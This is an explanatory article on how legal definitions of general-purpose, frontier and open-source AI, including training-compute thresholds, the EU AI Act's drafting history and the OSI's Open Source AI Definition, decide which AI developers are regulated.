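# How changing definitions of open-source, frontier and general AI change who is regulated

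## How a definition decides who is regulated

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use definitions to decide which developers have duties. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for companies that supply a "general-purpose AI model" in Europe and a stricter set for companies whose model carries "systemic risk". California's SB 53 covers developers of a "frontier model". Depending on the category, a developer may have to write technical documentation, test its model for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. A company just outside a category has none of that category's duties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models,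 block market access*.

Companies, campaigners and governments have fought over the meaning of three words. "Open source" comes from software, where it means code that anyone may use, study, change and share, and people disagree about how much of an AI model a developer must release for it to count as open source. "Frontier" refers loosely to the most capable models of the moment, though American state laws now tie it to the amount of computation used in training. "General" appears both in the EU's "general-purpose AI model", a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI.

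### The parts of a legal definition

A regulation must define what it covers, whom it binds, where it applies and from when. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" alone to define what a law covers. The usual definitions include game-playing programs that need no regulation. Some also exclude dangerous systems. For example, if AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians does not count as AI. Schuett preferred to start from a specific risk and define the law's scope by the techniques, uses or abilities that cause it.

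A legal definition is *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that don't need regulation, given the law's purpose, and *under-inclusive* if it leaves out cases that do. An over-inclusive AI law makes the developer of a harmless model pay for audits and paperwork, while an under-inclusive one lets a dangerous model go unexamined. Schuett also wanted definitions to be precise, easy to apply with the information at hand, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These goals conflict, since a numerical threshold is precise and easy to check but goes out of date.

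The EU's AI Act attaches duties to a category, general-purpose AI models, and then exempts some providers within it from part of those duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who places such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of these duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

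Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to prove for a finished model and harder for one that nobody has trained yet. The amount of computation used in training is easier to prove, so under Article 51 the Commission presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such capabilities, until somebody shows otherwise.

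The provider can try to rebut the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may attach arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. Filing an objection does not suspend the extra duties, which end only if the Commission accepts the objection.

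The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark scores and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new reasons. Crossing 10^25 is therefore sufficient, at least provisionally, but not necessary to bring a general-purpose model into the stricter category. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts this with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order set an interim reporting threshold of 10^26, and for general models that threshold alone determined whether a developer had to report, whatever the model could do.

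Legislators can also delegate the power to change a threshold later. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary by *delegated act*, a measure the EU can adopt without passing a new statute. Recital 111, one of the Act's introductory explanatory passages, lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold. An agency can usually update a definition faster than a legislature can, and often knows the technical field better. But a definition enacted by the legislature has more democratic legitimacy and gives opponents fewer grounds to challenge it in court.

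### Weights, licences and derived models

To apply any of these definitions, a regulator has to know what a developer made and how. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds the model text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, divides training into two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model its knowledge of language and the world. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

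Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. The developer sets out what others may do with the weights in a *licence*. A developer can put weights online for anyone to download and still restrict their use in the licence, as Meta did when it released Llama 3 under its own Llama 3 Community License.

Other companies can then build on the released weights, for example by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. The AI Act does not specify who then counts as the responsible developer, but the Commission's guidelines provide a rule of thumb. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Few companies come near that threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim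 and Koessler (2024) put the computation used for fine-tuning at usually around 1% of that used for pre-training, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model.

*Distillation* means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it gains much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the guidelines, the computation used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total.

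### Counting training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. This total is different from a processor's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 processor rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these processors running at full rated speed, and more in practice, because processors spend part of a training run waiting for data.

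A developer can count this way, multiplying the number of processors by running time, speed and average utilisation. It can also estimate the total from the design of the model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and the 6 counts the operations for each weight when the model processes one token. In the *forward pass*, in which the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The *backward pass*, which works out how to correct the model, takes about twice as many operations, or four more, because the computer has to calculate both the effect of changing the weights and the effect of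 changing the inputs, as *CWM* (2025) explains in its own derivation.

The estimate omits the computation a language model uses to relate each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it is relatively small when large models process passages of moderate length. The formula also has to be adjusted for *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their weights. For these, *UberWeb* (2026) sets N to the number of parameters active for each token, so a model can be very large on disk and still need fairly little compute to train.

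Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 family, is a simple case because it uses all its weights for every token. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, which is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American one of 10^26. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not move the figure across either threshold. With the same number of parameters, the model would have crossed the European threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion. By training compute alone, its developer would face the presumption of systemic risk under EU rules but would not have a frontier model under California's SB 53. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is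 Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* notes that SB 53 reserves its strictest rules for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. Even a company that large is covered only if it has a model above 10^26.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best current measure for initially sorting models. It tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it. Because it also tracks cost, a compute threshold spares small companies. But Heim and Koessler would not use compute to determine which safety measures a developer must take, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

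The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and its examples show how rough this measure is. One language model in the guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and puts it below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, about a sixth as many, but exceeds the threshold because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission can correct such results by considering what a model can do. For example, a system that only transcribes speech stays outside the category even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

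### How a developer's status changes

A developer can enter or leave a category without changing its model. This can happen when legislators amend the definition, a regulator reinterprets it, or changes in technology alter who fits the existing wording.

Small amendments to a definition can change which developers a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and covered only models that both exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The performance test would have covered new developers as better methods let them match that performance with less compute. Under the amended definition, developers would have become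 exempt as cheaper computation brought their training costs below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that did pass, at first covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

The Commission can change who is regulated without a vote by reinterpreting the AI Act's definitions. Recital 98 counts a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data, but the Act sets no amount of training compute for this category. The Commission chose one itself, based on the compute developers typically use to train a model of about that size. Its consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP, and its final guidelines raised this to 10^23, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explained that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits,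 which it considered unrepresentative of what the law was for. The 3.8-billion-parameter model above would have met the draft criterion but fails the final one, although the statute did not change. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so in practice most companies will plan around them.

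Technology changes a developer's status more slowly. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer whose largest run used 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 in roughly 20 months. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 as its threshold in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

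In Europe the same drift has led to a dispute over whether to use the delegated power. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a position, though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU did amend the AI Act that year through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But the threshold in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 is still 10^25.

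Capable models can also fall below a threshold as technology improves. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less training, and newer "reasoning" models do much of their computation after training, while answering a question. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveys the existing threshold laws, finds none that attaches a duty to that later computation. Progress also makes it hard to say whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Heim and Koessler see a case for lowering it, because a given amount of compute produces more ability every year, and a case for raising it, because cheaper compute allows smaller companies to reach it.

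## 2021–2023: "General-purpose AI" enters the EU AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment and education. It did not address general-purpose models, as Kazeeva (2026) notes in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*. The main duties fell on a system's *provider*, the company that put it on the market under its own name. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use the provider described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

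Regulating an AI system by its intended purpose works for a program that screens job applications. But the developer of a large language model may sell access to thousands of firms, some of which use it to screen applicants and others to write advertisements. Between 2021 and 2023, EU legislators tried treating such a model as having no intended purpose, treating every possible use as intended, and regulating it as a separate kind of product.

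The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, had to agree on the text. Governments take turns holding the Council's *presidency* for six months, and the government holding it drafts the Council's compromise texts.

### The Council excludes general-purpose systems, then covers them

Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the EU in late 2021. Its compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), stated that a general-purpose AI system had no intended purpose, so selling one did not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Under a new Article 52a, anyone who put such a system to a regulated use, or built it into a product with such a use, became the provider and took on the provider's duties. The article applied to both open-source and proprietary software.

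The model's maker therefore had no duties. A small company that built a hiring tool on the model would have had to meet all of them, including answering for the quality of training data it had never seen. This allocation suited Google and Microsoft. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that both argued to EU officials that the heaviest duties belonged with companies that chose a high-risk use, not with those that built general-purpose systems.

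France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach in May. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added a definition to the body of the law. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intended "to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples included recognising speech and images, answering questions and translating. The definition also covered systems released as open-source software.

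Under France's draft, the maker of a general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose had to meet many of the high-risk requirements itself, including those on risk management, data quality, technical documentation and robustness, but not those on record-keeping or human oversight. Because these systems had no intended purpose, any mention of one in the requirements was to be read as the system's possible high-risk uses. The maker also had to give downstream companies the information they needed to comply. France argued that the change divided responsibility more fairly along the supply chain.

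The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies altogether. It also exempted any other provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as the provider did so in good faith and had no "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

OpenAI, which then sold access to its language model GPT-3, objected to that last condition. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent EU officials a white paper. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself and expressed concern that the draft would cover all its general-purpose systems by default. It also argued that the condition would discourage companies from studying how their models might be misused, since a company that found reasons to expect misuse would lose the exemption, while one that never looked would keep it. OpenAI proposed exempting providers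 that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection was sound, but the proposed wording would also have exempted OpenAI, which said it already took such measures.

The Council of the EU did not adopt that wording. Its negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dates from 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the French definition and the misuse condition but postponed the duties. The Commission would first have to specify how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose systems, within 18 months of the law entering into force. It would do this in an *implementing act*, a detailed measure adopted under the supervision of national governments.

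Industry associations disliked this too. Bitkom (2022), which represents German digital companies, thought it inappropriate to leave such a central question to administrators. The employers' federation BusinessEurope had a more fundamental objection, that broad rules for general-purpose AI conflicted with the Act's risk-based approach.

### Parliament regulates the model itself

Parliament first planned to extend the list of high-risk uses. A committee draft of April 2022 would have added systems whose text a reader could mistake for human writing. OpenAI warned that this could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E inherently high-risk, and suggested relying on the Act's labelling rules instead. Parliament dropped the passage.

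Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, added a new category, the "foundation model". This was a model trained "on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Parliament reasoned that such a model could be reused in countless downstream systems, so it wrote duties for the maker directly into its version of the law. Even before anyone built a product on the model, its maker would have had to assess risks, prevent the model from generating illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training material.

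Perrigo, who obtained the white paper through freedom of information requests, concluded that OpenAI's lobbying appeared to have succeeded. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told him. The drafts support a narrower conclusion, because although Parliament removed the passage on human-like text, other companies were also lobbying for lighter rules, and the Council kept the condition that OpenAI wanted deleted. OpenAI said it had supported the separate category for foundation models, which replaced the threat of the full high-risk regime with a shorter list of duties, though these applied however customers used the model.

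Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety practices and asked politicians to regulate it, but refused when they proposed to make those practices a legal minimum.

### Three governments propose self-regulation

In autumn 2023 the Council and Parliament tried to reconcile their texts in three-way talks with the Commission, known as *trilogues*. The negotiators had already agreed on stricter controls for the most powerful models, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Then, in November, Italy, France and Germany circulated an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023).

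Germany, France and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They thought the Act should regulate applications, because the risks lay there and not in the technology. Companies would face no sanctions at first. Penalties could follow only after repeated breaches of the code, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

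France had drafted the first duties for makers of general-purpose systems eighteen months earlier, when it held the EU Council presidency. Its interests had since changed. Mistral, a start-up founded in Paris in 2023, and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing language models, and both lobbied against the planned rules.

France, Germany and Italy wanted the code of conduct to apply to companies of every size. An earlier proposal would have made it binding only on the largest providers, most of them American. The three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting over the change of approach, as Brussels Signal reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023).

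Spain, which now held the presidency, had to find a text that both sides could accept. On 28 November it sent governments the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which introduced the term "general-purpose AI model". Spain described the draft's obligations as very limited. The draft would have required all makers to evaluate and document their models. They could show compliance by following an approved code of practice or, if they rejected the code, by citing "self- or co-regulatory instruments". The draft added duties for models with systemic risk, and presumed that a model posed such risk if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

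A leaked draft of 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), changed much of this within eight days:

| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Presumption of systemic risk | 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users | 10^25 FLOP |
| Alternative to the code of practice | May include self-regulation | Commission must approve it |
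| Changes to the thresholds | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The first change helped makers of smaller models, who no longer had to run standard evaluations. Developers of the largest models faced stricter rules, because the draft lowered their compute threshold tenfold and added adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The three governments kept their codes of practice, but as a way to comply with legal duties rather than a replacement for them. Parliament also gained more say over future changes to the thresholds, because implementing acts mainly involve national governments.

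Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. *A Frankenstein-like approach* (Open Future, 2023), from a European think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, describes the agreement as combining the Council's terminology with Parliament's mandatory duties.

### Article 3(63) and the two tiers

Article 3(63) of the final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the company places the model on the market, so a model offered only through an online service can still qualify. The definition mentions models trained on large amounts of data by *self-supervision*, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, but does not require this method.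 It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

A general-purpose AI *system* is a product built on a general-purpose AI model that can serve a variety of purposes. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. The distinction allowed legislators to keep applying the rules on uses to systems and write separate duties for models.

The wording also changed what a regulator has to prove. In the Council's 2022 text, a system was general-purpose if its provider *intended* it to perform generally applicable functions. Parliament's definition depended on whether a model was *designed* for generality. Article 3(63) depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot leave the category by declaring a narrow purpose for a model with broad abilities.

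As a result, the final definition excludes some narrower products, such as transcription software. The 2022 text could have covered a company that sold only this software, because it listed speech recognition and translation as examples of generally applicable functions.

Kazeeva points out that the definition relies on the term "AI model", which the Act never defines, and no article sets how much generality is "significant". Negotiators left that threshold to an explanatory passage, proposed in the 6 December draft, which became the billion-parameter guideline in Recital 98.

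Besides the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose AI models, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

### Why generality moved duties to model makers

Under the 2021 proposal, duties arose once a company had chosen a use for an AI system. With a general-purpose model, another company usually makes that choice after the model has been trained, and it may be unable to inspect the training data or correct a fault in the weights. The model's maker can do both but doesn't know every way customers will use the model. The more general the model, the less likely it is that one company understands both the model and its uses, and the harder it becomes to assign all the duties to one company.

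The best argument for regulating only uses is that the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. OpenAI said in its white paper that it would not support using GPT-3 to decide whether someone was eligible for a job, but might support using it to suggest wording for a job advertisement, which a person would review before publication. If the law regulates the model, rules meant for hiring decisions also burden the advertising tool, and the model's maker must prepare for uses that may never occur. A more capable model is also not necessarily more harmful, which is why the researcher Jenia Jitsev, cited by Kazeeva, sees no scientific basis for regulating by any measure of capability.

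The case for regulating models rests partly on efficiency. A fault in one widely used model reappears in every product built on it, and the maker can correct it once. Without duties on the maker, each downstream company has to discover the fault separately and negotiate with a much larger supplier for information. Duties on the maker can therefore benefit small businesses that build on someone else's model.

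Some dangers also have no regulated user. The possible systemic risks listed in the 6 December draft included help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive cyber abilities and models that copy themselves. A person who wants help with a weapon will not register a high-risk application or carry out the required assessments. Only the maker, or whoever controls access to the model, can intervene beforehand. OpenAI's white paper supports this point, although it argued for lighter rules, by describing how the company reviewed customers who signed up for GPT-3, gave sensitive applications extra scrutiny and blocked repeated abuse.

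The disagreement is therefore about whether a risk can be identified and reduced before someone chooses a use. For hiring software it often cannot, because the harm depends on what the employer lets the program decide, but for weapons assistance the maker can test the model and restrict it before release. The final Act roughly follows this division, in that makers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to supply information, while makers of the most capable models must also manage risk. Both arguments are strong within their own area, but neither supports applying high-risk requirements to a general-purpose system merely because someone might put it to a high-risk use, as the French draft did for larger companies that had not ruled out such uses.

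OpenAI's controls worked only because customers used GPT-3 through the company's own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, which made open-source models a difficult case for negotiators.

### How open-source models got an exemption

The Council's 2022 text covered open-source systems on the same terms as others. Parliament's position of June 2023 exempted AI components under free and open-source licences unless they formed part of a regulated system, but denied this exemption to foundation models. Kazeeva dates the open-source exemption to the December agreement, which is right for general-purpose models, but Parliament had already adopted an exemption for smaller components in June.

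*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper by Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future, had argued instead for rules suited to open-source developers. The group included non-profit research organisations and two large hosting platforms, one of which, GitHub, is owned by Microsoft. According to Open Future's later summary, the proposal would require documentation and transparency for all models, which well-run open projects already provide, and place further duties only on the most advanced models. Research and development would remain outside the rules.

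The final Act resembles that proposal, but negotiators added an open-source exemption. According to *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (Castro, 2024), they worried about open-source AI because many of Europe's more successful start-ups had released open models. On 28 November, Spain asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk as a possible addition to the compromise. The question was still unsettled on 7 December, after overnight talks, when Reuters published *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023).

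The 6 December draft was still unfinished and contained two versions of the exemption. The version in the article on the Act's scope referred to a "free and open-source licence" without explaining the term. The version in the article on model makers' duties instead described a licence that allowed people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Both required the developer to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, but not the training data.

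The two versions also differed on which duties remained. In the first, the copyright policy was still in brackets, meaning negotiators had not decided whether open-source developers needed one. The second kept only the duty in "paragraph 1(e)", which had required a summary of the training data in the November draft. By 6 December, the summary had moved to 1(d) and paragraph 1(e) no longer existed. The agreed version required open-source developers to provide both the copyright policy and the summary.

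Open Future objected to the exemption within days of the agreement. Because the exemption removed documentation duties, an open-source model could legally be less transparent than a proprietary one. This gave companies that wanted to avoid paperwork a reason to adopt an open licence without otherwise being open. Open Future recommended limiting the exemption to AI systems, but legislators kept it for models.

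The exemption may lack a definition partly because it entered the negotiations so late, as Kazeeva suggests, but negotiators also had no accepted definition to copy. Jordan Maris, a former parliamentary staff member who says he was responsible for creating the exemption, wrote that nobody knew at the time what open-source AI meant. He made the comment in a discussion of *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, published by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Maris had by then joined the organisation and was promoting its definition of open-source AI, so he had an interest in stressing the gap, but the two versions in the December draft support his account. In his presentation *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, he recalls introducing a colleague from the Open Source Initiative to an adviser who had worked on the Act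 for a member of Parliament. The adviser said that legislators had added an exemption for open-source AI, and asked what open-source AI was.

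## 2022–2024: The dispute over what counts as open-source AI

Software has had a standard definition of open source since 1998. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains *The Open Source Definition*, a list of ten conditions derived from the guidelines of Debian, a free operating system. The licence must let anyone sell the program or give it away, change it and distribute the changed version. It must not discriminate against any person, group or "field of endeavor", so a developer cannot forbid businesses or genetic researchers to use the program. OSI explains in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* that it wants the widest possible range of people to contribute. If a country restricts exports of some software, the licence may remind users of the law but may not include the restriction itself.

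The conditions protect four freedoms from the free software movement: to use a program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To study or modify a program, people need its *source code*, the text that programmers write. Computers usually run a translated version that people can barely read. The definition therefore requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program" and rules out deliberately obscured code.

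### Why a model has no source code

An AI model comes with some ordinary software, such as the programs that train and run it. But what the model can do depends mostly on its weights, which no person wrote and nobody can read like a program. OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* compares this with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, other people can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it. A training run, by contrast, is hard to repeat with the same result, even for the model's own developer.

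People cannot read a model's weights, just as they cannot read compiled software, but weights are much easier to alter. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model on new examples without seeing the original training data. However, a researcher may need that data to find out whether the model has memorised a passage, and a developer may need it to retrain the model without certain material. The preferred form for modifying a model therefore depends on the modification, and much of the later dispute was about whether that form includes the training data.

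Software licences are also a poor fit for weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's architecture is code but its weights are data. Developers have nonetheless released weights under software licences such as Apache 2.0, most of which do not mention data. The paper recommends open-data licences instead and calls the current practice an untested legal grey area. OSI takes no position on whether copyright protects weights. The paper also cites a count in which about 65% of models on the hosting platform Hugging Face had no licence.

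### Licences that restrict use

BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL) in 2022. Such licences let people download, modify and share a model but prohibit some uses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses as examples. A developer that has published its weights cannot monitor who uses them, so the licence is one of its few ways to discourage misuse. But the Open Source Definition does not let a licence restrict how software is used, even to prevent harm, so a licence that bans mass surveillance fails the definition just as one that bans genetic research does.

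Meta's licence caused a bigger dispute, because Meta advertised its Llama models as open source. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it required companies with 700 million or more monthly users to request a separate licence. Fortune (2023) noted that this seemed to bar some of Meta's social media competitors from using the model, such as Snapchat, which had 750 million users.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets most people use, copy, modify and distribute the model free of charge. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release has no rights until Meta grants them, "in its sole discretion". A company that grows that large later keeps its licence. Everyone must follow Meta's acceptable use policy and display "Built with Llama" on products that contain the model. If a user breaches the terms, Meta can end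 their licence, and they must then delete the model. Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence automatically.

Meta has changed some of these terms. The Llama 3 licence prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model, which ruled out distillation into a competitor's product. The Llama 3.2 licence allows this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* kept the user cap. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives individuals and companies based in the EU no rights to the family's *multimodal* models, which handle images as well as text, but they may use other companies' products that contain them.

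Meta described its licence as a balance between open access and protection against misuse. Preventing misuse could justify the acceptable use policy, but not the user cap, which excludes a company because of its size, whatever it plans to do with the model. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, OSI argued that the Llama 3 licences fail the 1998 definition because they discriminate against certain users and restrict fields of use. The 1998 definition was enough to assess these licences, but a new one was needed for models whose developers released the weights under an unrestricted licence and published little else.

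### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

OSI began consulting on a definition of open-source AI in 2022, according to Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), and opened the drafting to the public in October 2023. More than 100 people from 27 countries took part, according to OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). OSI also acknowledges there that regulatory needs, particularly in the EU, significantly influenced the work. "Regulators are already watching the space," OSI's then head, Stefano Maffulli, told TechCrunch.

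OSI published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. It applies the four freedoms to AI systems and specifies what a developer must release so that others can exercise them. The developer must publish the weights under OSI-approved terms. It must also publish all the code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data, under OSI-approved licences.

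The developer must provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", but does not have to publish all the training data. This information includes a complete description of all the data, including where it came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled. The developer must also list all the data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it.

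OSI changed this test during drafting. In version 0.0.8, a skilled person had to be able to "recreate" an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The final text dropped the reference to similar data and asked for a "complete" description of the data, where the last draft before release had asked for a "detailed" one.

The definition gives no benchmark or margin of error for deciding whether two models are substantially equivalent. OSI gives the example of a hospital that uses the description of another hospital's records to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. A model trained on the new records might or might not perform much like the original, depending on how the two groups of patients differ.

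Before the definition's release, volunteers tested it on existing models. The models that passed were Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder from LLM360, and T5 from Google. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

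BLOOM and Llama 2 failed to qualify as open source for different reasons. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compares Llama 2 with BloomZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. BloomZ's developers had published the training code and documented the data in detail, so the main obstacle was the licence's restrictions on use. Meta had released only scripts for running Llama 2, and described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Llama 2 would therefore fail even if Meta removed every restriction from its licence.

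OSI calls these results part of the drafting process and not certifications. It reviews licences and other legal terms, not individual AI systems, so a regulator that adopted the definition would itself have to check the code and data information.

### The argument over training data

Many critics of the OSAID thought it let developers withhold too much. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model "gets programmed". On that view, releasing a model without its data is like releasing a program without its source code, so the OSAID contradicts the older definition of open-source software.

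Research on OLMo supports the critics on the freedom to study. Researchers inserted new facts into OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot them. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), OSI cites this experiment as a benefit of open-source AI. OSI says the researchers used the full training dataset and *checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved during training). The OSAID doesn't require developers to release either, so a model could meet the definition and still be impossible to study in this way.

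Access to data can also let outsiders find faults that a developer did not report. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point to LAION, an open collection of images and captions used to train image generators. Outside researchers audited it and found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes. A developer can accurately describe the sources and filters of such a dataset without knowing that it contains this material.

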